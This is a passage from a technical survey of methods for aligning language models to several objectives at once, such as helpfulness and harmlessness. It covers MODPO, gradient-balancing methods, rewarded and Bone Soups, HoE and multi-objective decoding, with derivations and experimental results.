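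PAMA first sets every negative advantage to zero, so training encourages good responses but never directly discourages bad ones. He and Maghsudi show that the length of the combined gradient is at most the weighted average of the advantages multiplied by a factor that is the same for every objective. PAMA minimises the weighted average, which requires only n numbers. The minimum is the smallest advantage, so a response with advantages of 0.8 and 0.3 counts as 0.3, and one with 0.8 and −0.5 counts as zero.

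PAMA saves computation by replacing the gradient's length with an upper bound. A result of zero may mean only that one objective had no positive advantage, even if the original gradients do not cancel. In He and Maghsudi's experiments, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum on pairs such as positive sentiment and length. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented it for maths, it reached an accuracy of 0.36, against 0.83 for fixed weights. Lu and Jiang also found that it failed to learn, probably because a weak model rarely writes an answer that is better than expected on accuracy, brevity and clarity at once.

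GAPO, the method from Li and colleagues, addresses the pull of small gradients. It divides each gradient by its length, or by the length squared, before looking for the shortest combination. Objectives with larger gradients then improve more. To save memory, it uses only the gradients of the network's last layer. On Mistral-7B, reward models gave these scores:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
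|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO (divided by length) | 7.48 | 7.92 |

The reward models used to score GAPO had also guided its training, but GPT-4o also judged its answers to be good on both qualities. A variant called P-GAPO adds up the rescaled gradients using weights that users choose. It skips the search for the shortest combination, so it loses the guarantee that every objective improves. In the two-parameter example, weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness would again make harmlessness worse. P-GAPO mostly beat the weighted sum of rewards at weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and did slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

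*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, which keeps the user's weights and needs no reward models. RACO computes a DPO loss for each objective from that objective's own comparisons, then takes the weighted average of the gradients. It adds a correction to this average that favours the objective that would otherwise improve least. The correction is always shorter than the weighted average.

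Without a further limit, the correction can favour an objective the user considers unimportant. RACO therefore caps each objective's weight in the correction at the user's own weight. If the user chose 0.8 and 0.2 and the correction's weights were 0.2 and 0.8, the capped weights are 0.2 and 0.2. Chen and colleagues prove that training approaches points where the gradient of the user's weighted loss is zero. The correction changes the path training takes, and perhaps which of these points it reaches, but the weighted loss remains the target.

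On Reddit summaries, RACO produced better Pareto fronts between quality and brevity than weighted DPO with both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of comparisons in this dataset. On safety questions, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, RACO beat weighted DPO more than half the time in ten of twelve settings. Its win rates across all twelve ranged from 48% to 70%.

### Can avoiding conflict stop training too early?

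Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods like MGDA avoid making any objective temporarily worse, even when doing so would lead to a better policy. They argue that training therefore stops at a cautious compromise.

A fully flexible policy has no such valley. If another policy dominates the current one, mixing in a little of it lowers no objective's expected reward and raises at least one. The objection therefore depends on the fact that real networks can't always make that small change directly. Three-response examples like the one at the start of this section can mislead on this point. In that example, accuracy fell because training followed the weighted sum, although a step towards the best response would have raised every objective.

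Pareto-Lenient Consensus (PLC), by Tan and colleagues, reduces an objective's penalty when the others gain enough. If a response has a negative advantage on one objective and the combined weighted advantage S of the others is above zero, PLC multiplies the negative advantage by 2σ(−S/τ). With τ = 0.05 and S = 0.1, 24% of the penalty remains. The penalty approaches its full size as S approaches zero.

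With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, PLC averaged 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama-3.1-8B, against 7.03 for GAPO. This is better evidence that the method works than that the explanation is right, because a higher final score doesn't show that training crossed a valley. The results also varied erratically with τ. Another danger is that the rule gives harmfulness less weight when a harmful answer is more helpful. PLC still scored higher than GAPO on harmlessness in this test (9.28 against 8.87), but a developer would need to check harmlessness on requests where harmful answers are especially useful.

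The objection applies less to RACO, which appeared two months earlier. Its correction is always shorter than the weighted gradient, so the two can't cancel, and RACO keeps updating the model until the weighted gradient itself is zero. An ordinary weighted sum also accepts a loss on one objective when the weighted gain on the others is larger.

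## Can preference data replace reinforcement learning when there are several objectives?

For a single objective, DPO replaces reinforcement learning by fitting the language model directly to recorded comparisons. Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, does the same for a weighted sum of rewards. Only one objective needs comparison data, and the others can be scored by a reward model or a rule.

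### From the weighted sum to a loss

Let k be the objective with comparison data, say helpfulness. The derivation starts from the closed-form policy of the first section, solved for the weighted reward:

w·r(x, y) = β log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The left side contains all the objectives. Moving every term except w_k r_k to the right and dividing by w_k isolates helpfulness:

r_k(x, y) = (β/w_k) log(π_w(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + (β/w_k) log Z(x) − (1/w_k) Σ_{j≠k} w_j r_j(x, y)

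As in DPO, the term with Z(x) cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt. Write Δ for the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value, and h for the log-ratio log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Training then minimises the average of

−log σ( (β/w_k) Δh − (1/w_k) Σ_{j≠k} w_j Δr_j )

over the comparisons for objective k. This is the DPO loss with β/w_k in place of β, and with a *margin* subtracted, which is the weighted difference in the other rewards. If helpfulness has all the weight, the margin is zero and the loss is DPO's again. In Zhou and colleagues' code, the change takes two extra lines.

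They also prove that the margin does not restrict what the model can learn. For any reward on objective k, some policy satisfies the equation above, up to a constant per prompt that can't be determined from comparisons. With accurate margin rewards, enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is therefore lowest at π_w, the optimal policy for reinforcement learning on the same weighted sum.

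MODPO replaces reinforcement learning but still uses reward models. Developers can train the margin rewards once and reuse them for all weights, although Chen and colleagues, who introduced RACO, object that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weights. For the harmlessness reward, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model with DPO on the harmlessness comparisons and used β times its log-ratio. This model also served as the harmlessness-only end of the front. A conventional reward model worked about equally well.

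### When the preferred response should lose

Suppose beta is 0.1 and both weights are 0.5. The response that people chose for its helpfulness is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 2 on harmlessness. The weighted difference is

0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−2) = −0.5

and the best policy's log-ratio gap is −0.5/0.1 = −5. Compared with the reference policy, the trained policy divides the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by e⁵, about 148. It has learned to favour the response labelled as rejected.

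The loss gives the same answer. With β/w_k = 0.2, the first term is 0.2 · (−5) = −1. The margin is (1/0.5) · 0.5 · (−2) = −2, and −1 − (−2) = 1, which is the gap in helpfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 means that 73% of people find the chosen response more helpful.

The reversal comes from disagreement among the labels. A single label could not produce it, because the loss on one comparison always falls as the chosen response becomes more likely. Before training, the gap Δh is zero and the loss contains σ(2), so the model implies that 88% of people would pick the chosen response. A label that agrees pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.12, and one that disagrees pushes it down with a strength of 0.88. Since 73% of labels agree and 27% don't, the average push is 0.09 up and 0.24 down. The gap keeps falling until the implied share is 73%, which happens at Δh = −5.

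Most datasets have only one label per pair, so any disagreement between labels has to come from similar pairs. A network that memorised every label would favour the chosen response. MODPO therefore depends on the network generalising across pairs, and on developers stopping training before it memorises the labels.

Zhou and colleagues push the reliance on disagreement to its limit for cases where no objective has comparisons. They label pairs of responses at random, as if by coin flips, and minimise

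−log σ(β Δh − w·Δr)

Because each response wins half the time, the average loss is lowest when the expression in brackets is zero. Δh then equals w·Δr/β, which is the gap of the best policy. The model therefore learns only from the scores, not from the random labels.

*When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (2026) handles conflicting pairs more simply, keeping the DPO loss but giving a pair less weight if its label conflicts with another score, such as harmlessness. Training on such pairs with ordinary DPO worsens that score, while training on pairs whose label agrees with the score improves it. The paper derives a threshold for the average weight of the conflicting pairs, above which the harm to the score outweighs the improvement. If the threshold is 1 or more, plain DPO is already safe. MODPO's margin also weakens conflicting pairs. In the example, it cuts the initial push from the agreeing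 label from 0.5 to 0.12, before the factor β/w_k.

### Mixing DPO losses is a different method

When every objective has its own comparisons, a developer can skip the reward models and minimise a weighted average of the DPO losses:

w₁ · L₁ + w₂ · L₂

Zhou and colleagues call mixing the DPO losses *DPO loss weighting* and use it as a baseline. It resembles MODPO but has a different solution, because it averages preference probabilities, whereas MODPO adds up rewards.

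In the example, 73% of people prefer the chosen response for helpfulness and 12% prefer it for harmlessness. If both datasets contain the pair equally often, the mixed loss is lowest when the model's implied preference is the average, 42.5%. Solving σ(β Δh) = 0.425 gives a log-ratio gap of −3.0 instead of −5. Other cases differ more:

| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Reward differences | Gap under MODPO | Gap under mixed DPO losses |
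|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 and −2 | −5 | −3.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 and −6 | −25 | −5.5 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 1 and −3 | −2 | +1.0 |

The second row shows that the severity of harm has little further effect on the mixed loss once nearly everyone agrees which response is more harmful, because making that response even more harmful barely changes the probability of preference. In the last row, the two methods favour different responses. Mixing losses is reasonable if the developer wants to weigh votes, but it doesn't solve the weighted-reward problem.

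Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) tested mixing with more objectives in *MGDA-Decoupled*. They trained two small models on UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates four responses to each prompt on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They left MODPO out because it needs reward models. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the best-rated response in the dataset.

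On Gemma-2-2b, mixing the four losses equally raised the net win rate (wins minus losses) from 4.7 to 5.9 percentage points on instruction following and from 17.7 to 19.1 on helpfulness. None of the gains on single objectives was statistically significant, and neither was the overall gain. Only the paper's own variant of MGDA, which divides each objective's gradient by its loss before looking for the shortest combination, had a significant overall gain, of 2.3 points. It reached only 6.6 on instruction following and 19.4 on helpfulness. All the models changed little during training, partly because training was unstable at a beta below 0.5, so the test provides little evidence about how the methods compare when training changes a model substantially.

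### The 2023 experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on safety and long-form question answering, using models with 7 billion parameters. For safety, they used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, whose prompts try to provoke harmful answers. For question answering, the model had to answer from a given Wikipedia text. The dataset, QA-Feedback, has comparisons of overall quality, along with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness.

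The main baseline was reinforcement learning on the weighted sum. Another was best-of-n, which samples n responses and returns the one with the highest weighted score. On the safety task, where both objectives have preference comparisons, the baselines also included DPO loss weighting and *DPO soups*, which average the parameters of two models, each trained with DPO on a different objective.

In one version of the safety test, two existing reward models labelled the preference data and later scored the results, so the true objectives were known. MODPO's fronts between helpfulness and harmlessness were at least as good as those of reinforcement learning, and better than those of DPO soups and DPO loss weighting. MODPO tended to do better than reinforcement learning on helpfulness and slightly worse on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy to improve with reinforcement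 learning because a model only has to learn to refuse.

At a beta of 0.1, MODPO's KL divergence from the reference policy was no higher than reinforcement learning's. At a beta of 0.5, MODPO had a larger lead over reinforcement learning, but part of that lead came from its somewhat higher KL divergence.

They attribute the weakness of DPO loss weighting partly to learning from two noisy datasets at once. The difference in targets shown in the table above is another possible cause, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

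The experiments with the original human labels measured how often each model beat the starting model. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because asking GPT-4 to rate the helpfulness of answers to such prompts broke its content policy. MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

On question answering, MODPO beat reinforcement learning at similar KL divergence for all three pairings of overall quality with another objective. The lead was clearest for relevance and factuality, whose reward models give only +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence. Such coarse rewards may have made the reinforcement learning gradients noisier. However, the reward models used in training also scored the results. Best-of-n far outscored every other method on this task because it used those same models to pick its responses, and Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison.

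Some of the high scores also came from models copying whole passages from the source text, which they sometimes did when factuality or completeness had most of the weight. Copying satisfies both objectives at once, so for a test with three objectives, Zhou and colleagues replaced completeness with overall quality to keep the objectives in conflict. MODPO's front was well ahead of reinforcement learning's in that test too.

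The best-known result is the saving in computation. These are the GPU hours for training one language model:

| Task | MODPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

MODPO took a little under a third of the time that reinforcement learning took. This excludes the time to train the margin reward models, which are shared across all choices of weights. Part of the saving came from not needing a value network, which predicts future rewards during reinforcement learning. Newer reinforcement learning algorithms such as GRPO don't need one either, so the advantage may be smaller today.

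The quality results need more caution than the timings. Zhou and colleagues evaluated each run at every tenth of a pass over the data and plotted only the results that were on a front. No humans judged the answers, and the tasks did not include long conversations or mathematical reasoning.

### What MODPO leaves unsolved

MODPO changes how developers reach the best policy for a weighted sum, but the policy itself is the same, so everything in the earlier sections about what weighted sums can and can't reach also applies to MODPO. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes MODPO as a form of Chebyshev scalarization that keeps safety above a required threshold. Zhou and colleagues list linear scalarization among the limitations of their work, and the loss contains no threshold. If the chosen response in the example were better by 3 on helpfulness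 instead of 1, the weighted difference would be +0.5 and the model would favour the more harmful response.

The derivation would not work for a Chebyshev rule. It has to solve the combined reward for r_k, which is impossible if the combined reward depends only on the worst objective, because r_k drops out whenever another objective is worse. The version with random labels avoids that step and could use a Chebyshev score for each response as its reward. Zhong and colleagues applied Chebyshev scalarization to DPO losses in *Panacea*, a separate method. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* is a closer fit for a developer who wants to guarantee a minimum level of safety. It also learns from pairwise preferences, but maximises one objective subject to lower limits on the others.

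Each choice of weights still needs its own training run. Varying the weights of three objectives in steps of 0.1 gives 66 combinations, which would take 264 GPU hours to train at four GPU hours per model.

The loss also becomes badly scaled when the objective with comparison data has little weight, because it divides by w_k. Here is the example again with less and less weight on helpfulness:

| Weight on helpfulness | β/w_k | Margin | Effect of an error of 0.1 in the harmlessness difference |
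|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −2 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −18 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −198 | 9.9 |

At a weight of 0.01, a label that agrees with the chosen response has practically no effect at the start of training, while one that disagrees has more than 50 times the effect it has at equal weights. A small error in the harmlessness reward is enough to outweigh the helpfulness label. Zhou and colleagues did not use this loss with a weight below 0.1 in their two-objective experiments. A developer who needs a smaller weight can build the loss around another objective that has comparison data, or use the version with random labels, which never divides by w_k.

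A more basic limit is that the comparisons and margin scores cover only responses collected before training. If the model starts writing a new kind of bad answer during training, nothing in the dataset marks it as bad, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward models would at least score it. Training on preference data takes less computation largely because it omits this feedback.

### ParetoHqD: choosing the data instead of the loss

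Gu, Wang and colleagues, in *ParetoHqD*, also work mainly from existing responses, but they drop the comparisons and train the model to imitate a few well-chosen examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Score every response in the dataset on each objective.
2. Collect the responses on the Pareto front. If there are too few, remove them, find the front of what remains and add it, and so on.
3. For each choice of weights, draw a line from the ideal point in a direction that the weights determine. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the 100 collected responses closest to that line.
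4. With two objectives, have three of these models (those nearest to the two extremes and to equal weights) answer 10,000 more prompts. Select the best answers in the same way, and fine-tune each copy again on 50 of them.

If scores run from 0 to 1, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a line from (1, 1) through (0.7, 0.3). Along this line, the shortfalls from the maximum scores have a ratio of 3 to 7. With two objectives, Chebyshev scalarization aims for the same ratio at the same weights. The selection can therefore choose responses in a dent in the Pareto front. In the toy example, response C lies on the line for equal weights, so it ranks ahead of A and B.

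Gu and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives. They counted a response as collapsed if it repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words. The table also includes Rewards-in-Context, which trains one model on prompts that state the response's scores.

| Method | Hypervolume | GPU hours | Collapsed responses |
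|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on weighted sums | 0.378 | 2,273 | 35% |
| MODPO | 0.507 | 514 | 14% |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.633 | 132 | 42% |
| ParetoHqD | 0.753 | 56 | 7% |

The table supports Zhou and colleagues' finding that MODPO takes less compute than reinforcement learning and can perform better. ParetoHqD did best on every measure, and each extra choice of weights takes only about half a GPU hour per round of fine-tuning. However, its lead in hypervolume is partly an artefact. Reinforcement learning and MODPO took so much compute that Gu and colleagues trained them for only five choices of weights, compared with eleven for the other methods, and fewer points usually cover less of the front.

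In Gu and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the reduction in collapsed responses came from using a small set of good examples. When they fine-tuned on the full dataset, 36% of responses collapsed. This fell to 6.7% with 100 examples picked by weighted sum, and to 6.1% with 100 picked by direction after the first round of training. Gu and colleagues blame the collapse on weighted sums, which can assign the same total to responses with very different trade-offs and so teach the model conflicting patterns, but the low rate in their own weighted-sum control points to another cause.

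The directions did help spread the models out. On the original dataset, which had a convex front, the weighted sum picked many of the same examples for different weights, so the resulting models were alike. To test a concave region, Gu and colleagues had to build a subset of the data that contained one, and the weighted sum selected no examples from that region. The toy example shows the same gap between single responses, which matters for ParetoHqD because the method learns by imitating single responses.

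## Can separately trained models be combined afterwards?

A developer could train one specialist model per objective and combine the specialists once someone has chosen the weights. With four objectives, this takes four training runs, while training a separate model for each point on a fine grid of weights takes hundreds. Averaging the specialists' parameters gives a single network that needs no more compute to run than the original. Combining their predictions has a stronger theoretical basis, but every specialist has to run for every token.

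### Rewarded soups

The recipe for a rewarded soup is short. Rame and colleagues start from one pretrained model, train a separate copy on each reward, and average the copies parameter by parameter:

θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ

Here θᵢ holds all the parameters of specialist i, and the proportions λᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. A user can set the proportions equal to the weights, or try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the best.

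It is surprising that averaging the parameters of separately trained models works at all, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of how it can fail. An attention layer, which relates the tokens of a text to each other, depends on the product of two matrices, Q and K. Reversing the signs of both leaves the product unchanged, so the network behaves exactly as before. But averaging the original with the reversed copy turns both matrices into zeros, which makes the averaged network useless.

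Networks trained from the same pretrained model usually avoid this problem because their parameters stay close together. Researchers use the term *linear mode connectivity* when performance stays good all along the straight line between two sets of parameters. Rame and colleagues extend the idea to several rewards, and rest their method on two working hypotheses:

- Linear mode connectivity: on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the average of the specialists' scores, taken in the same proportions.
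- Pareto optimality: the averaged models together cover the whole Pareto front that the training procedure can reach.

Linear mode connectivity means only that a soup is at least as good as choosing a specialist at random for each response. The soup can still be worse than a model trained on the same weighting of the objectives.

### The quadratic case

Rame and colleagues prove that both hypotheses hold approximately when the rewards are quadratic functions of the parameters. In the simplest version, reward i is highest at θᵢ and falls with the squared distance from it:

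Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − cᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

The number cᵢ is the sharpness of the peak. These rewards are concave, so linear mode connectivity holds automatically. Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives the best parameters:

θ = (w₁c₁θ₁ + … + wₙcₙθₙ) / (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ)

The best model is thus a soup, but its proportions depend on how fast each reward falls away from its optimum as well as on the weight given to each objective. If harmlessness falls four times as fast as helpfulness and the two are weighted equally, the best mix is 80% harmlessness specialist and 20% helpfulness specialist.

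Sharpness can also differ from one parameter to the next. Each parameter then has its own ideal proportion, but a soup uses the same one for the entire network. Take two rewards, and let M be the largest ratio between their sharpness in any single parameter. Suppose also that each specialist scores Δ below the other on the other's reward. With equal weights, the best soup falls short of the best possible weighted sum by at most

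(Δ/4) · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

This is zero when M is 1, about 3% of Δ when M is 2, and 17% when M is 10. The quadratic form is a realistic approximation only while the specialists stay close together.

### The first tests, and a failure

In 2023, Rame and colleagues tested soups on LLaMA-7B. They trained LoRA adapters instead of the whole network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each large matrix and adds to it a product BA of two thin, trainable matrices. On two summarization tasks, with one reward model for the quality of a summary and another for its factual accuracy, they compared soups made from two training runs with models retrained for several choices of weights. They defined hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better:

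| Task | Rewarded soups | Retrained models |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Soups were 8% worse on the news task and 1% better on the Reddit task, and they needed only a fraction of the training. On both tasks their front lay above the straight line between the specialists, as linear mode connectivity requires. This still held on the news task after Rame and colleagues doubled the training length.

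Soups did worse when the rewards conflicted strongly. In image captioning, retrained models beat them on a pair of rewards that included METEOR, a metric whose use in training lowered the other scores. Strong conflict probably drives the specialists further apart. It also makes the rewards differ more in sharpness, which weakens the guarantee.

Soups did much worse in a later test on Reddit summaries. When Jiang and colleagues evaluated SURF, soups had a hypervolume (higher is better) of 0.75, compared with 3.76 for models trained at evenly spaced weights. The soups were also very unevenly spaced, with a coefficient of variation of 1.69. For six models, that means one of the five gaps between neighbours made up at least two thirds of the total distance. The proportions changed in equal steps, so the scores must have barely moved at most steps and jumped at one.

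The two Reddit tests had a lot in common, including, it appears, both reward models:

| | Rame and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | 7 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Learning rate | 0.000014 | 0.00005 |
| Passes over the prompts from the shared start | 1 | 12 |
| Strength of the KL penalty | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Length of a summary | 16 to 32 tokens | 16 to 32 tokens |

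A stronger conflict between the rewards is an unlikely explanation, because the reward models were the same. Model size is more plausible, since a larger network may have more room for changes that don't interfere with each other. Distance between the specialists is also plausible, since a higher learning rate and more passes over the data tend to move them further apart. The numbers of passes aren't directly comparable, though, because Jiang and colleagues used only 4,096 prompts. Their limited training budget, which they also mention, seems an unlikely explanation, because less training should keep specialists closer together and make averaging easier.

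The way they averaged the adapters may have contributed. They interpolated the adapters' parameters, and averaging B and A separately is not the same as averaging the products BA. With equal proportions, the merged update is

¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

This contains only a quarter of each specialist's update, plus two cross terms that never occurred in training. Rame and colleagues also used LoRA, so this explains the difference only if they merged their adapters differently.

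A test on one small model is not enough to reject the method, but it is a reason not to assume that soups work whenever the specialists start from the same model. Soups have since become a common baseline for other methods, including Panacea. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) also uses them as a baseline for its method, LambdaMix.

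### Bone Soups: training the ingredients on mixed rewards

In one captioning test, Rame and colleagues improved their front by adding a model trained on equal weights to the soup. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, take this further and train every ingredient on a mixture of rewards. They illustrate the reason with two rewards and a model that has only two parameters, x and y:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

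r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at (1, 1) and (3, −1). Bone Soups could instead use one ingredient trained on weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and another trained on 0.4 and 0.6. These are the results for a user with equal weights:

| Model | x | y | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 2 | −0.60 | −2.600 |
| Even soup of the specialists | 2 | 0 | −3.500 |
| Best soup of the specialists (29% and 71%) | 2.43 | −0.43 | −2.857 |
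| Even soup of the mixed ingredients | 2 | −0.58 | −2.601 |

Using the objective weights as mixing proportions causes about 70% of the ordinary soup's loss, which tuning the proportions recovers. No soup of the specialists can recover the rest, because the best models for different objective weights lie on a curve, while the soups lie on a straight line between its ends. Models trained on mixed objectives are closer together on the curve, so the line between them stays near it.

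To find the proportions for given weights, Xie and colleagues solve a small set of linear equations. The ingredients' training weights, combined in the chosen proportions, must equal the user's weights. With two objectives and a share b for each ingredient's main objective, this gives

λ₁ = (w₁ − (1 − b)) / (2b − 1), λ₂ = 1 − λ₁

If b is 0.7, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 require proportions of 1.25 and −0.25. A negative proportion puts the merged model on the line through the ingredients but not between them, where nobody has trained a model. In the two-parameter example, a user who cares only about r₁ would need proportions of 3 and −2, which give a model at (1, 0.06). Its r₁ is 0.87 below the maximum, which the ordinary specialist reaches. Bone Soups can therefore improve the middle of the front while making its ends worse.

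Xie and colleagues chose b from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 using trial runs a fifth of the full length. They tested the method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the first three pairs of objectives below, and on T5-large, an older and smaller model, for the others. Higher hypervolume is better.

| Objectives | Rewarded soups | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.24 |
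| Faithfulness and human preference, in summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Factuality and relevance | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Completeness and relevance | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factuality and completeness | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The improvement is consistent, but mixed ingredients may not account for all of it. After merging, Xie and colleagues also push the model 10% to 50% further from its starting point, in the direction training had moved it. This can raise rewards even without better ingredients, and the scores don't include a KL penalty for the extra distance. When they used mixed ingredients but kept the user's weights as the proportions, the front was worse than that of ordinary soups for one question-answering pair, factuality and completeness, and only slightly better for the other two. So the equations for the proportions matter at least as much as the ingredients.

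### HoE: choosing proportions for each input

A soup uses the same proportions for every prompt and in every part of the network. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, drop both restrictions. Their method, HoE, has three levels:

1. The *LoRA experts* are compressed versions of the specialists. HoE subtracts the pretrained parameters from each specialist's and reduces the difference to a small adapter. It also builds experts for intermediate weights by merging specialists with a non-linear rule, which strengthens changes that help every objective and suppresses conflicting ones.
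2. The *router experts* are small linear layers throughout the network. They read its internal state and set the proportions of the LoRA experts at that point. Each router is trained for one choice of weights, with the LoRA experts frozen and a Chebyshev objective.
3. *Preference routing* finds the stored experts whose weights are nearest to the user's, and blends them so that their weights average to the user's.

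The output of a layer with input h is

Wh + ω₁(h)B₁A₁h + … + ωₙ(h)BₙAₙh

where W is the pretrained matrix and the ωᵢ are the proportions. If they didn't depend on h, this would be a soup that averages the products BA correctly. With routers, the model can lean on the harmlessness expert for a dangerous request and on the helpfulness expert for a recipe, even though the user's weights are the same.

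In seven comparisons with two objectives each, HoE's fronts dominated those of soups and came close to those of retrained models. HoE's fronts still dominated those of soups without the routers, so the non-linear merging must account for part of the gain. Li, Du and colleagues describe HoE as free of model training, but they assume the specialists already exist, and the routers must be trained with reinforcement learning.

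Karouzos and Aletras independently tested a simpler version with two adapters, a model merged from them, and a router. On Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 5.44 for helpfulness, the highest of the methods they compared with their own. On Olmo 3 7B, it had a higher hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness than LambdaMix.

### Multiplying the specialists' probabilities

Averaging parameters relies on an empirical regularity. Combining the specialists' predictions has an exact justification, which follows from the closed-form solution in the first section. For a specialist trained perfectly on reward i, that solution is

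πᵢ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β) / Zᵢ(x)

Raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the results:

π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · πₙ(y|x)^wₙ = π_ref(y|x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ) · exp(w·r(x, y)/β) / (Z₁(x)^w₁ · … · Zₙ(x)^wₙ)

The weights sum to one, so the reference policy is raised to the power of one. The last factor doesn't depend on the response, so rescaling the product to make its probabilities sum to one gives π_w, the best policy for the weighted sum. The formula no longer contains the rewards, so a developer needs only the specialists.

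The toy example with responses A, B and C shows how this differs from choosing a specialist at random. These are the probabilities for a uniform reference policy, a beta of 0.1 and equal weights:

| Response | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Coin flip | Rescaled product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a full answer | 99.7% | 0.005% | 49.9% | 42.2% |
| B, a refusal | 0.005% | 99.7% | 49.9% | 42.2% |
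| C, a cautious partial answer | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 15.5% |

The last column matches the policy calculated directly from the weighted rewards in the third section. A coin flip favours responses that either specialist often gives, while the product favours responses that neither specialist makes very unlikely. The compromise C therefore becomes about 60 times as likely as before.

This also makes the product sensitive to errors in small probabilities. If the helpfulness specialist gave C a probability of 0.025% instead of 0.25%, the product would give C only 5.5%. Such errors are likely, because a specialist seldom samples the responses that matter most for a compromise. Shi and colleagues bound the loss from imperfect specialists, but their bound depends on the largest error in any response's log-probability.

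The KL penalty is essential for the same reason. Without it, the specialists would always give A and B, whether C scored 0.4 or 0.9 on both objectives. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that without a suitable penalty, no method that uses only the specialists and the reference policy can guarantee a good compromise, and this applies to soups as well.

The product also helps explain why soups sometimes work. Multiplying probabilities in this way amounts to averaging *logits*, the scores a network gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. If the specialists differ only in the final linear layer, averaging their parameters has exactly the same effect. If they differ elsewhere but remain close, Rame and colleagues show that averaging parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging predictions, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between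 the specialists. A soup then approximates the averaged logits with less computation. Shi and colleagues also prove that the approximation can fail even with perfect specialists, because the best policy may not correspond to any average of their parameters.

### Decoding one token at a time

Rescaling the product over every possible text is infeasible, so Shi and colleagues apply the product to one token at a time. Their method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), runs all the specialists on the text so far, averages their logits using the user's weights, and appends the token with the highest average.

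This is an approximation even with perfect specialists. Under the exact policy, the probability of a next token s is proportional to

π₁(s)^w₁ · … · πₙ(s)^wₙ · F(s)

where each πᵢ(s) is specialist i's probability for s given the text so far. F(s) is the sum, over all possible ways to finish the response after s, of the weighted product of the specialists' probabilities for that ending. It equals 1 if they would all continue in the same way, and gets smaller the more they would disagree. Decoding token by token leaves this factor out.

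Suppose that both specialists are equally likely to begin a response with either of two openings. After the first opening, they continue identically. After the second, each gives 99% probability to its own preferred ending and 1% to the other's. With equal weights, F is 1 for the first opening and 2 · √(0.99 · 0.01), or about 0.2, for the second. The exact policy therefore chooses the first opening 83% of the time, but a rule based only on next-token probabilities gives both openings the same probability. That rule can lead the model into a response that the specialists would continue very differently.

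MOD also uses greedy decoding, so Shi and colleagues could not measure its KL divergence from the reference policy and compared only rewards. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, MOD beat soups on every pair of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With equal weights on all three, its overall reward was 12.8% higher. It fell behind retrained models in balancing harmlessness with humour, and slightly behind MODPO on safety. Xie and colleagues found a smaller advantage over soups. On the same size of Llama 2, MOD's hypervolumes were 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62, against 1.06, 1.12 and 0.61 for soups.

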